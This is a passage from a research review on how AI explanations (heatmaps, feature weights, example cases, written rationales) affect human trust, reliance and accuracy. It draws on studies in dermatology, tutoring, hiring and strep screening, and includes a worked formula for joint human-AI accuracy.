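Users with different roles may need different explanations, regardless of skill. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, a review, argues that an endoscopist may need to see where a lesion is, a pathologist may need evidence traceable to tissue features, and a patient needs a plain account of what the result means. This is a design argument, not an experimental finding, but the three groups do at least make different decisions.

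### Intuitions about the outcome, the features and the AI

Chen, Liao and colleagues show how people's own reasoning about a task affects how they use an explanation. Half of their participants judged from a short profile whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The other half read an online biography and chose the person's profession from five options. Everyone judged 16 cases alone and then the same 16 with an AI's prediction and an explanation. The researchers picked cases so that the AI was wrong on 6 of the 16.

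Each participant saw two types of explanation, each for eight cases. Feature-based explanations used LIME to show how much each input affected the AI's prediction, as bars beside the profile or coloured highlights on words in the biography. Example-based explanations showed the two most similar cases from the training data, with the AI's prediction and the correct answer for each.

Participants drew on three sorts of intuition:

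- Intuition about the outcome is a sense of what the answer should be. One participant, who knew that some truck drivers are well paid, chose to ignore the AI's prediction about a driver. People with only a weak sense of the answer studied the explanation and tended to defer if they found nothing wrong.
- Intuition about features concerns which facts matter, how much, and in what combination. For example, one participant thought that being self-employed might matter less for someone in a trade.
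- Intuition about the AI's limits concerns when it is likely to fail. People became suspicious when it had misjudged similar cases or gave a lot of weight to gender.

Any of these could lead someone to override a prediction, rightly or wrongly. The two types of explanation supported them to different degrees, and accuracy also differed between the two types.

| Task | Person alone | With feature-based explanations | With example-based explanations |
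|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61.1% | 60.6% | 71.1% |
| Profession | 60.0% | 64.4% | 71.2% |

The AI alone scored 62.5%, so people with examples did better than the AI and better than they did alone. The improvement over working alone was significant for professions (p = 0.04) but not quite for incomes (p = 0.07).

Feature-based explanations seem to have interfered with people's own judgement. One participant said the highlights led them to "scan the pink, scan the blue" instead of reading. In 95 decisions made with feature-based explanations, the AI and the participant's original answer were both right. Participants still switched to a wrong answer in six of these, mainly because they disagreed with some part of the explanation, such as the exact weight of a feature. This never happened in 88 such decisions made with examples. The six decisions are the study's most direct evidence of harm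 from mismatch, because the explanations led people to abandon correct answers they had reached themselves.

The examples helped more by revealing when the AI was unreliable than by matching how people decide. When the AI was wrong and had also misjudged both examples, participants made the correct decision 20 times out of 23. When it was wrong but had judged both examples correctly, they did so 9 times out of 33. An explanation that showed similar cases without their correct answers would not have given this warning.

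The study had no prediction-only condition, so it cannot show whether either type of explanation was better than the AI's answer alone. Its participants were also unusually well placed to spot an AI's weaknesses, since 73% either used machine learning tools often or considered themselves experts.

Asking people which explanation they preferred would not have identified the more useful one. Eleven people preferred feature-based explanations and ten preferred examples, but seven of the eleven who preferred features performed better with examples.

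### Lay people and physicians

If people check an AI against their own knowledge, those who know more should respond differently from those who know less. Beginners often gain the most from AI assistance. The review *From algorithm performance to clinical value in AI-assisted skin cancer diagnostics* describes a randomised trial in which trainees outside dermatology were 54.7% accurate with an AI and 30.7% accurate without one. The trial did not isolate the effect of explanations.

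*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared explanations in two large experiments. In one, 623 lay people judged whether moles were melanomas or harmless. In the other, 153 primary care physicians listed up to three possible diagnoses for photographs of various skin conditions. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026.

The researchers assigned each participant to one of four displays. All four gave the AI's prediction. One added only its confidence, another a heatmap, another similar images with the same diagnosis, and the last a written explanation by GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could interpret images. Everyone judged 12 images with and without the AI. For lay people, accuracy changed as follows, in percentage points:

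| Shown with the prediction | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence alone | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written explanations made lay people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. People were still more accurate on average because the AI was right on 10 of every 12 images. When the AI was wrong, written explanations reduced accuracy significantly more than showing its confidence alone (p = 0.035). Final accuracy did not differ significantly among the four displays.

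Written explanations helped physicians least on average. They raised the accuracy of the first diagnosis listed by 17.7 points, compared with 25.8 for the prediction with confidence alone. This 8.1-point gap could be due to chance (p = 0.27; 95% confidence interval from 20.7 points worse to 4.4 points better). In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe reports for MIT News that clinicians did best with the prediction alone, which is true of the averages but leaves out this uncertainty. Written explanations did bring physicians' confidence closer to their accuracy.

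Incorrect predictions barely changed the physicians' accuracy. Xu and colleagues interpret this as resilience, but another possible explanation is that the physicians' accuracy had little room to fall, since their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without the AI. Lay people, who had an easier task, started at 69.7%, so their accuracy could fall much further.

A fairer test of expertise compares the physicians with 320 medical students who did the same task. Xu and colleagues counted participants as deferential if they were right only on images that the AI also got right. Deference was more common among students than physicians by an estimated 6.7 percentage points (confidence interval 0.4 to 13.0). It was also more common among people with less expertise in skin disease. These results support an effect of expertise, though perhaps a small one. They concern deference to the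 AI in general more than responses to any one kind of explanation.

In Xu's own account, quoted by Zewe, clinicians check an explanation against a diagnosis they already have in mind, while lay people use it to form one. This fits what Chen, Liao and colleagues heard from people with strong and weak intuitions about the outcome. The dermatology experiments do not test Xu's account directly, because they recorded participants' decisions, confidence and questionnaire answers but not their reasoning.

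The main numbers did not change on publication. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) gives the same figures for written explanations in both groups and notes that the physicians' gap was not significant. The title changed to *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people*, and one claim became weaker. According to the preprint's abstract, showing the AI's suggestion first led to worse outcomes in both groups when the AI was wrong. The published abstract, as given in a Stanford list of publications, says only that this order "may lead to stronger anchoring bias", the tendency to favor whatever one sees first.

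The weaker wording is appropriate because the preprint found no difference in final accuracy between people who saw the AI's suggestion first and people who decided first. Physicians may still be less resistant when the AI goes first. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from his department, Columbia DBMI, Xu says that written explanations led physicians to defer particularly strongly to the AI when it went first.

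### Tutors who rejected good advice

Expertise can also lead people to reject advice they should take. In *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025; not the ProtoPNet team), 47 trained tutors and 48 lay people judged whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. GPT-4 supplied a label that was right 80% of the time, either alone, with highlighted phrases, with written reasons, or with both. Each participant judged 20 responses under each of these four conditions and another 20 without the AI.

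The researchers counted under-reliance whenever the AI was right and the person's decision was wrong:

| Shown with the AI's label | Tutors | Lay people | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20.6% | 13.4% | 0.023 |
| Highlighting | 20.2% | 9.9% | < 0.001 |
| Written reasons | 15.6% | 11.5% | 0.20 |
| Both | 16.0% | 8.3% | 0.008 |

With highlighting, tutors under-relied more than lay people did. Tutors under-relied at almost the same rate when they saw only the label. The gap widened with highlighting because lay people followed correct advice more often. With written reasons alone, the two groups did not differ significantly. The researchers compared the groups within each condition but do not report testing whether the gap changed between conditions, so this is weak evidence that explanations affect tutors and lay people differently.

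Tutors also followed the AI's mistakes less often, but because the AI was right four times out of five, they lost more correct answers by rejecting good advice than they gained by rejecting bad advice. Their overall accuracy was 71.2%, against 74.7% for lay people. Their scepticism didn't reflect greater skill at this task, since without the AI they scored 69.6% and lay people 71.4%. A job title is therefore a poor guide to expertise, and anyone describing a group of users should measure how well they do unaided.

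### A procedure for recording users' reasoning

The following steps are practical advice drawn from this evidence. Nobody has tested them as a package.

1. Recruit people from every group that will see the explanation, with a range of experience. Use real cases, including some that the model gets wrong.
2. Hide the AI. For each case, record the person's answer and confidence, and score the answer. Without this record, disagreement about the answer can look like disagreement about the reasons. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, clinicians' trust in the AI's decisions averaged 7.55 when they agreed with its diagnosis and 4.8 when they did not.
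3. Ask people to think aloud as they decide, and write down their exact words. If the case is an image, have them point to each cue as they mention it.
4. Number the cues in the order they come up. Mark the one that settled the answer and any that the person considered and dismissed.
5. Build a feature list from these words and give it to a larger group to see how common each cue is. Before merging two terms, ask users whether they mean the same thing.
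6. Test the most common cues with pairs of cases that are alike in other respects. If changing a cue never changes anyone's answer, people may be naming it out of habit.
7. Compare the records by experience and by unaided accuracy. If people fall into distinct groups, keep a separate description for each.

Here is an invented record of three people judging the same mole from a photograph:

| Person | Answer (confidence, 1–5) | Cues in order | Own words |
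|---|---|---|---|
| Physician A | Refer (4) | Edge, colour | "ragged", "two browns" |
| Physician B | Refer (3) | Difference from the patient's other moles, colour | "the odd one out" |
| Patient | Wait (2) | Pain, recent change | "doesn't hurt" |

A heatmap over the mole's edge would match physician A's reasoning but not physician B's, because B mainly compares the mole with others that may not be in the photograph. Both physicians would still refer the patient. The patient's own cues are not visible in the image, so no heatmap could match them.

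## Predicting when an explanation will lower trust

With a record like this one, a designer can predict where an explanation will differ from its users' reasoning, but she still has to work out whether the difference will bother them. Physician B, who compares a mole with the patient's other moles, might not mind a heatmap that highlights the mole's edge, or might stop trusting the model.

Researchers have suggested several reasons why B's trust could fall. B may have expected the model to reason as a physician would, or may take the heatmap as a sign that the model is bad at judging moles. People may also trust advisors more when the advisors seem to think like them, and a heatmap may be too much work to interpret. Most of the evidence for these ideas is indirect, because the experiments varied something other than mismatch, such as the model's accuracy.

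### Violated expectations

When a model gives the same answers a person would, users can easily assume that it reached them the same way. Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, proposed that an explanation can lower trust by contradicting this assumption. Their participants played a social media administrator looking for offensive tweets. Each person labelled 15 tweets alone, then labelled them again while seeing a classifier's predictions. The classifier was right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time, depending on the group. Some groups saw only the predictions, some also saw highlights on the four words that had most influenced each prediction, and some also saw highlights on four random words.

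To check that the highlights described as faithful really were, the researchers gave each classifier only the highlighted words. The most accurate classifier repeated its original prediction 98% of the time, compared with 74% with random words.

The participants then filled in a questionnaire about trust. These are the average scores of the 286 who gave valid answers:

| Classifier's accuracy | Verdict only | Faithful highlights | Random highlights |
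|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 3% | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

Accuracy affected trust more than explanations did. The explanations never raised trust, and for the best classifier they lowered it by 0.3 points. If the groups were about equal in size, each had roughly 32 people, and a t-test on these rounded figures gives a p-value of about 0.01 before correction for multiple comparisons.

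Papenmeier and colleagues attribute the drop in trust to an "expectation mismatch", in which people expected human-like reasons but saw statistical associations. But they did not ask participants what they had expected or whether the highlights surprised them. Faithful and random highlights also lowered trust in the best classifier equally, so trust in it can't have depended much on what the highlights revealed about its reasoning. Perhaps people found the highlights distracting.

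The results for the 76% classifier are more informative. Random highlights lowered trust in it, but faithful ones did not. This suggests that people react to an explanation's content, at least when they have already seen the model make several mistakes. However, random highlights are meaningless, and a faithful explanation of unfamiliar reasoning might not lower trust in the same way.

Papenmeier and colleagues also measured behaviour, by counting how often participants gave up a correct label for the classifier's wrong one. With the 97% classifier, this happened in 36% of the possible cases with faithful highlights, 17% with random highlights and 6% with the verdict alone. So the people who saw faithful highlights reported less trust but were misled more often. Each participant had at most one chance to be misled by this classifier, so each percentage rests on about 30 decisions or fewer.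 The researchers call their behavioural results ambiguous.

In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, 2026), 218 participants rated six applicants for a job as an insurance and finance clerk. They saw each applicant's CV and an algorithm's suitability score, which was accurate for three applicants and 40% too low for the other three. Half of the participants also saw a bar chart of how five features, such as final grade and English skills, had counted for or against the applicant. After each rating, participants reported how closely the score matched their expectations and how much they trusted the algorithm.

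Participants found inaccurate scores more unexpected than accurate ones (3.36 against 2.74 on a five-point scale) and trusted the algorithm less after seeing them (2.53 against 2.97). Once the researchers controlled for how unexpected a score was, its accuracy had no further effect on trust. This is fairly good but not conclusive evidence that surprising answers lower trust. Participants rated surprise and trust at the same time, so annoyance at a score may have affected both ratings. The researchers also made surprise central to their analysis only after preregistering a different model.

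When an applicant's score was too low, the bars in the chart explaining it were too low as well. For example, one chart showed an applicant's above-average grade and fluent English as lowering the score. People who saw the charts stayed closer to the inaccurate scores than people who saw none (p = 0.003), and they felt they understood the algorithm better. Hunsicker and colleagues had instead predicted that people would compare the chart with the CV, notice the conflict and find the score more surprising. Seeing a chart had almost no relationship with trust (r = −0.04).

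In this study, reasons that plainly conflicted with the evidence did not lower trust. The researchers suggest that merely having an explanation may have reassured people. An explanation can violate a user's expectation only if the user has one and reads closely enough to notice the conflict. In exploratory tests, the results did not differ significantly between participants who had worked as recruiters (about 40%) and the rest, although experienced users might be expected to notice such conflicts more often.

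### Apparent incompetence

People lose more trust in an automated aid when it makes mistakes on a task that seems easy. In two experiments published in 2006, people searched for targets with an automated aid. Some had an aid that missed targets anyone could see, while others had one that erred only on difficult trials. The first group trusted the aid less, disagreed with it more on the difficult trials, where they most needed help, and performed worse overall. False alarms had much the same effect as misses.

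*Learning From the Slips of Others*, a paper on how the brain responds to a machine's errors, suggests that easy mistakes do more damage because they stand out. It compares them to "automation surprise", which an operator feels when, for example, an autopilot behaves in a way that does not fit the operator's mental model of it. People also often expect automation to be flawless, so a few errors can lead them to underestimate its reliability, according to *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*.

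These findings concern wrong answers. Applying them to explanations requires assuming that people treat a strange reason as a mistake even when the answer is right. A sonographer who sees the model match the back of one skull to the forehead of another may think it has made a beginner's error, and may then doubt its estimate. Some of the sonographers did come to doubt estimates that had not changed, but that study didn't vary how foolish the explanations looked.

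The effect of mistakes on easy tasks may also depend on how much people know about AI. Current models can fail at things people find simple and succeed at things they find hard. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) tested whether mistakes on easy tasks put people off more than mistakes on hard ones, by having participants bid for the use of an AI tool. The researchers reasoned that cautious people would pay less for a tool that fails on easy tasks because it is harder to predict. Seeing more errors reduced use, but the effect of difficulty was concentrated among participants who rarely consumed content about AI. This result comes from an exploratory analysis, but it makes sense because someone who already knows that AI sometimes fails at easy tasks has less reason to conclude from one such mistake that a model is bad at everything.

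### Similar ways of deciding

People tend to like others who resemble them, and some researchers think this extends to software. In *The Role of Similarity in e-Commerce Interactions*, Al-Natour, Benbasat and Cenfetelli (2005) asked 181 online shoppers to choose a laptop for a friend with help from an automated assistant. The shoppers chose from six models that differed on 11 attributes. Some versions of the assistant weighted every attribute by its importance and added up the results, while others ruled out any laptop that fell below a cut-off on an important attribute. The researchers also varied whether the assistant was dominant or submissive.

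Shoppers trusted the assistant more and found it more useful if they felt it made decisions the way they did. Those who thought it had a similar personality enjoyed using it more, but this similarity had no significant direct effect on trust. *The Adoption of Online Shopping Assistants* (2011), a later paper by the same researchers, reports that perceived similarity generally had larger effects than people's descriptions of the assistant's decision process or their own. This is close to what the mismatch hypothesis predicts, because it concerns how a decision is made and not just the recommendation.

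The direction of the effect is uncertain. Shoppers rated similarity and trust in the same questionnaire after using the assistant, and someone who liked the assistant might well say that its method was like theirs. Al-Natour and colleagues tried to address this by computing similarity from separate descriptions of the shopper's and the assistant's methods. The computed scores predicted how similar people felt, but both descriptions came from the shopper. The assistant may also have changed how shoppers chose, or how they remembered choosing. A stronger test would record each person's method first, then randomly assign them an assistant that did or did not share it.

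Other results are mixed. When Park and colleagues let people choose a chatbot advisor, people did not clearly prefer one whose reasons matched their own, although the experiment measured which advisor people picked, not how much they trusted it.

In interviews for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, seven clinicians wanted explanations that fit their thinking, and one senior doctor preferred a method because "it fits with my ground truth". Four wanted plausible explanations that could either reinforce or challenge their view, so a good match was not all that clinicians wanted. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, found 11 studies out of 57 in which clinicians' trust was in line with what the AI could do. It lists alignment with clinical reasoning as one influence, along with the quality of explanations, signals of the AI's confidence and feedback on its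 performance. With so many influences, it is hard to tell how much alignment contributes by itself.

### Mental effort

Someone who struggles to work out what a heatmap means may blame the model. Nicolson and colleagues suspected something like this but did not measure mental effort. The time their participants spent on each image is a poor measure of it, because people who give up on an explanation also spend less time.

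Interviews with clinicians provide better evidence. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) reviews two studies of physicians and pharmacists by Naiseh and colleagues, both involving cancer treatment. In the first, participants skipped explanations that seemed redundant, too complex or irrelevant, or that delayed the decision. In the second, several said they would be reluctant to use the tool because some of its decisions took so much effort to understand.

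In the second study, participants found some types of explanation easier to understand than others, but the type made no difference to how technically competent they thought the system was. This suggests that hard explanations lead people to ignore them more than to distrust the system. The difference matters to designers because a shorter explanation might win back people who have stopped reading, but would do little for people who have read it and think the model is wrong.

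### Strep throat: less trust, better diagnoses

In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, Gomez, Smith and colleagues (2024) compared an AI with the modified Centor score, a tool clinicians already knew. The score estimates the chance of strep throat from a patient's age, fever, cough, neck glands and tonsils. 121 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants each diagnosed four patients from a description and a photograph of the throat with the help of the Centor score, and then four different patients with the help of the AI's verdict.

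Participants saw one of three kinds of support alongside the AI's verdict. One group saw the AI's accuracy figures. Another saw feature contributions, shown as bars for how much redness, pus, enlarged tonsils and a "strawberry tongue" had each counted toward the verdict. The third saw four example cases, two with the same verdict and two with the opposite one. Participants rated their trust and understanding on seven-point scales.

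| Support | Trust | Understanding | Strep cases identified | Other cases identified | Other cases sent for a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centor score | 4.95 | 5.20 | 10% | 75% | 30% |
| AI with accuracy figures | 4.65 | 4.68 | 62% | 77% | 45% |
| AI with feature contributions | 4.62 | 4.97 | 60% | 65% | 51% |
| AI with examples | 4.82 | 4.82 | 62% | 90% | 40% |

Trust was significantly lower than with the Centor score when the AI came with feature contributions (p = 0.019) or accuracy figures (p < 0.001), but not when it came with examples (p = 0.33). After adjustment for differences between participants, trust fell by 0.24 points with feature contributions and 0.10 points with examples, and a direct comparison found no significant difference in trust among the three versions of the AI (p = 0.59). These results therefore don't show that examples protect trust better than feature contributions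 do.

Clinicians trusted the AI less than the Centor score but diagnosed far more of the strep cases when using the AI. They agreed with the AI's advice in 63–76% of cases, compared with 42% for the score. The study's design exaggerates this gain, because the AI was a mock-up that gave a plain positive or negative verdict and was always right, whereas the Centor score never put the chance of strep above 17%, even for patients who had it. Anyone who took that number literally would have answered "negative". The lower trust did show in clinicians' follow-up decisions, as they sent more patients without strep for a confirmatory test when the AI came with accuracy figures or feature contributions.

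The study offers little support for the mismatch hypothesis. Gomez and colleagues note that, of the displays, feature contributions most resemble the Centor score, since both list signs that clinicians know how to look for. If unfamiliar reasoning were the problem, this display should have kept the most trust, but its average trust was the lowest of the three. The researchers think clinicians trusted the Centor score because they knew it well and professional bodies endorse it. The study compares a new tool with an established one, and because no group saw the AI's output without any support, it cannot show whether explaining the AI raised or lowered trust.

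### Explanations that restore trust

Some explanations raise trust instead. In the three experiments of *The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003), students looked at slides of terrain and decided whether a camouflaged soldier was present, with help from an automated aid. They trusted the aid at first. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted it, even when it was reliable, unless the researchers had explained why it might err. Students who knew the reason trusted the aid more and relied on it more, sometimes when this was unwarranted.

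This explanation was about the aid's failures in general, whereas a heatmap or a prototype is about one prediction. Even so, the result suggests that people can tolerate a machine that works differently from them if they know what the difference means. A sonographer might be less troubled by an odd match if someone had told her that the model ignores where in the image a patch lies, and when this causes errors. Nobody appears to have tried this with prototypes. If it worked, it could also make her too willing to accept matches that really are bad.

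The Rosenbacke review provides broader but less precise evidence. Of its ten studies of clinicians, five found that explanations raised trust, two found that they could raise or lower it depending on their form, and three found no clear effect. None found only a decrease. The studies were weak, and all had at least a moderate risk of bias. One included only two physicians, and another did not clearly report how many clinicians took part. Several relied on people's opinions of explanations. One of these asked pathologists whether explanations had increased their trust, rather than measuring trust with and without them; 70% agreed and about 10% disagreed. The reviewers searched the literature in March 2023, so they also missed most research on explanations written by language models.

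Later papers can make the review sound closer to the mismatch hypothesis than it is. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* cites it for the claim that explanations can reduce trust when they are "poorly matched to the task". The review mainly attributes reduced trust to explanations that are complex or contradictory. Also, an explanation can suit a task without resembling the way a particular clinician does it.

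### Signs that trust is likely to fall

A designer can look for warning signs by asking the people who supplied the records of reasoning to react to the explanation, and by measuring how much they trust the model without one. In the tweet experiment, faithful highlights lowered trust only in the classifier that people trusted most, and the sonographers showed a similar pattern.

No one has tested whether any of these signs predicts a loss of trust in a new group of users.

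| Sign | How to look for it | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Users think the displayed reasons are nonsense | Show explanations of correct predictions and ask what, if anything, is wrong with them | Moderate. Random highlights lowered trust in one classifier, but job raters overlooked reasons that contradicted the CV |
| The model seems to get something easy wrong | Use cases that nearly everyone judged correctly unaided | Good for wrong predictions, weak for odd explanations of right ones. Possibly less of a problem among people who follow AI |
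| Users say the model does not decide as they do | Ask them to describe both methods, starting with their own before they see the model's | Limited. Shoppers' ratings of similarity and trust went together, but either could have caused the other |
| Users skip the explanation or cannot restate it | Watch them use it, then ask for it in their own words | Limited to interviews, and a better sign of neglect than of distrust |
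| Users already have a tool they trust for the job | Ask what they use now and who recommends it | One study, in which the tool's reputation may explain the result |
| Users trust the model highly without an explanation | Measure trust in a prediction-only condition | Weak, because a high rating also has further to fall |

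## Working out what happens to accuracy

Users who lose trust in a model often follow its advice less. Their decisions get worse if they stop following good advice, but can improve if they stop following only bad advice.

### What lower reliance costs

For decisions that are either right or wrong, this formula gives the accuracy that a user and an AI reach together:

accuracy = a[f_c + (1 − f_c)u_c] + (1 − a)(1 − f_w)u_w

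Here a is the chance that the AI is right, f is how often the user follows it, and u is how accurate the user is when deciding alone. The subscripts c and w mark the cases the AI gets right and wrong. When the AI is right, a user who follows it is also right, and one who doesn't is right with probability u_c. When the AI is wrong, only a user who decides alone can be right.

Suppose an AI helps nurses judge whether wounds are infected, and it is right 85% of the time. Deciding alone, the nurses are right on 68% of the cases the AI gets right and 50% of those it gets wrong, or 65.3% overall. If they follow the AI 70% of the time, whether it is right or wrong, and decide alone otherwise, their accuracy is 0.85 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.68) + 0.15 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 79.1%. The table compares this with other ways of using the same AI.

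| What the nurses do | f_c | f_w | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the AI | 0 | 0 | 65.3% |
| Follow it 70% of the time | 0.7 | 0.7 | 79.1% |
| Follow it less on all cases | 0.5 | 0.5 | 75.2% |
| Follow it less only where it is wrong | 0.7 | 0.2 | 82.8% |
| Always follow it | 1 | 1 | 85.0% |
| Follow it only where it is right | 1 | 0 | 92.5% |

When users follow the AI less often, and equally so across all cases, accuracy moves from the AI's level toward the users' own. This lowers accuracy whenever the AI is more accurate than its users. In this example, accuracy falls by about 2 points for every 10-point drop in how often users follow the AI.

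If nurses follow the AI less often on both its right and wrong answers, but the drop is larger on the wrong ones, their accuracy can rise or fall. Each point of following lost on right answers lowers accuracy by a(1 − u_c), or 0.27 points, while each point lost on wrong answers raises it by (1 − a)u_w, or 0.075 points. To break even, following would have to fall 3.6 times as far on wrong answers as on right ones. That ratio would be about 12 if the AI were right 95% of the time, and about 1 if it were right only 60% of the time. An explanation that makes people follow a very accurate model less often is therefore likely to lower their accuracy, even if it also helps them catch some mistakes.

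The nurses who always follow the AI do better than those who have learned to reject most of its mistakes. Raees and Papangelis warn against calling this appropriate reliance, because people who always follow the AI are not telling good advice from bad. They also can never do better than the AI. That would require complementarity, in which a person and a model make mistakes on different cases and so can do better together than either could alone. If the nurses followed only 20% of the AI's wrong answers, they would have to follow at least 78% of its right ones to score above 85%.

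Numerical estimates need a different calculation because people can move part of the way toward the model's estimate. If w is the weight of advice, the final error is (1 − w) × the first error + w × the model's error, counting underestimates as negative. For the sonographer who started six weeks too low with a model that was one week too low, cutting the weight from 0.8 to 0.5 would increase her final underestimate from 2 weeks to 3.5. Relying less on the model makes her less accurate here, but it could make her more accurate if the model had the larger error.

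### Finding the numbers

A designer who has recorded users' unaided answers can run the model on the same cases and calculate a, u_c and u_w. The rate of following is harder to measure because it requires cases where the person's first answer differs from the AI's. Both *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) and *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) restrict the measurement to these cases.

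Here, f_c is the share of wrong first answers that people correct when the AI is right, and 1 − f_w is the share of right first answers that they keep when the AI is wrong. Counting how often people's final answers match the AI's would give a much higher figure. With two possible answers, nurses who switch to the AI's answer in 70% of disagreements would end up agreeing with it on about 90% of all cases.

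How often users agree with an AI overall is also a poor measure of their accuracy. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two-thirds of the time and users who agree with it two-thirds of the time. The users would be right on every case if they overrode only its mistakes, but on a third of cases if they overrode only its correct answers.

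In a pilot study with 121 lay people, the same researchers showed some participants the expected return from granting or refusing a loan, alongside the AI's recommendation. These participants tended to follow the AI more, especially when it was wrong. The results are preliminary, but they illustrate how an explanation can raise f_w more than f_c.

### Formats that users have to translate

An explanation can also change users' own accuracy, which the formula treats as fixed. If the nurses still followed the AI 70% of the time but their own judgement became 10 points less accurate, their joint accuracy would fall from 79.1% to 76.1% without any change in trust.

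This could happen when a display does not suit the task. Iris Vessey's 1991 cognitive fit theory predicts that people solve problems faster and more accurately when the format of the information fits the task. Graphs suit spatial tasks, such as spotting a relationship, and tables suit symbolic tasks, such as reading off an exact value. The review *Decision making with visualizations* reproduces materials from an experiment by Vessey and Galletta that showed a year of deposits and withdrawals in both forms. The graph makes it easy to see whether the gap between deposits and withdrawals is widening, while the table is better for finding how much someone deposited in April.

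Vessey writes that when the format fits, there is "no need to transform the mental representation" (quoted in TheorizeIt's *Cognitive fit theory*). When it doesn't, people have to convert the information in their heads. According to *Decision making with visualizations*, this uses limited working memory, so the amount of conversion helps predict how slow people are and how many errors they make. The theory also has support beyond graphs. In *Using Geographical Information Systems for Decision Making*, people made faster and more accurate decisions with maps than with tables when the task depended on which areas bordered each other.

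More recent evidence suggests that fit is not the only thing that matters. Keller, Czienskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Assessment in Peacekeeping*, note that the early studies often asked people only to find and read information. In their own experiment, 186 people, nearly all without military experience, played a soldier at a checkpoint who had to classify approaching vehicles as hostile or not. Everyone applied the same rule, based on the number of occupants, whether the vehicle slowed down, and any other signs of a threat. But the rule came in one of three formats:

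| Format | Average error rate | Could reproduce the rule perfectly from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Short tree, which stops as soon as the answer is clear | 10.1% | 93.5% |
| Complete tree, which always asks all three questions | 12.6% | 79.0% |
| Table of all eight combinations | 13.1% | 48.4% |

People made significantly fewer errors with the short tree than with either alternative, so format alone can affect accuracy. The researchers describe classifying one vehicle as a symbolic task, which should have favoured the table over the complete tree, but error rates for those two formats did not differ significantly (p = 0.75). The short tree probably did better because there was less to remember.

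This is only indirect evidence about explanations, because participants had to apply the rule themselves rather than judge an AI's advice. But if interpreting the heatmaps did distract the sonographers, as Nicolson and colleagues suspected, their own estimates could have become less accurate even if they trusted the model as much as before.

Cognitive fit depends on whether the format suits the task, not on whether it matches the user's reasoning, so a familiar format can still fit badly. For example, a clinician may be used to a table of measurements, but a graph would show more clearly whether a fetus's growth is slowing.

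### Learning the wrong reasons

Users may also adopt the reasoning in an explanation. If that reasoning is bad, they could make worse decisions even after they stop using the AI. Most of the evidence comes from experiments with incorrect explanations, which are wrong for every user, whereas a mismatch depends on how the particular user makes decisions.

Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Be Fooled*, asked 160 people to classify buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. Participants classified six buildings alone, then 12 with whatever help their group received, then six more alone. One group had no AI. The others saw a label from OpenAI's GPT-4o, either by itself, with a correct explanation, or with an incorrect one. The label was always right. The incorrect explanations mentioned things visible in the picture but described features of a different style.

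| Group | Accuracy on the 12 buildings | Accuracy afterwards, alone | Change since the first test (points) | Score for describing the styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60.8% | 51.3% | −2.9 | 57.2% |
| Label only | 87.9% | 65.4% | +13.8 | 62.4% |
| Correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% | +13.7 | 60.0% |
| Incorrect explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% | +11.2 | 54.6% |

While the AI was available, people shown incorrect explanations were significantly less accurate than people shown correct ones (p = 0.021), but not significantly less accurate than people who saw only the label (p = 0.29). Because the AI was always right, the formula reduces to f_c + (1 − f_c)u_c. If we use the accuracy of the group without AI as u_c, people followed the label about 81% of the time with correct explanations, 69% with none and 64% with incorrect ones. Average trust was slightly higher with incorrect explanations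 than with the label alone, so distrust probably does not explain why people followed the label less often with incorrect explanations than with none.

The results do not support the abstract's claim that incorrect explanations impaired people's ability to do the task on their own afterwards. The group that saw incorrect explanations improved by 11.2 points over its first test, and its final accuracy was not significantly below that of any other group. Its accuracy fell sharply once the AI was gone, but the fall was almost the same for people who had seen only the label, so it mainly reflects the loss of the AI's answers.

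The remaining damage was to people's understanding. At the end, participants described each style in their own words, and a language model graded the descriptions. People who had seen incorrect explanations scored lower than people who had seen only labels (p = 0.046 after correction for multiple comparisons), but not significantly lower than people who had never had an AI. The session took about 15 minutes, so the experiment cannot show whether the damage lasts.

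People who saw correct explanations learned no more than those who saw only the label. Their final score was the highest, but subtracting each group's improvement from its final score shows that they also started about seven points ahead of the other two groups with AI. This head start may explain some of their lead while the AI was available, although the groups' first scores did not differ significantly.

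These participants were mostly novices, so they had little reasoning of their own for an explanation to contradict. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how people pick up reasons than of how they react to a mismatch. It suggests that faithfully showing a model's bad reasoning to beginners is risky, because they may learn it. A mismatched explanation could likewise improve users' judgement if the model relies on a better cue than they do, but this experiment did not test that.

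### When incorrect explanations work as warnings

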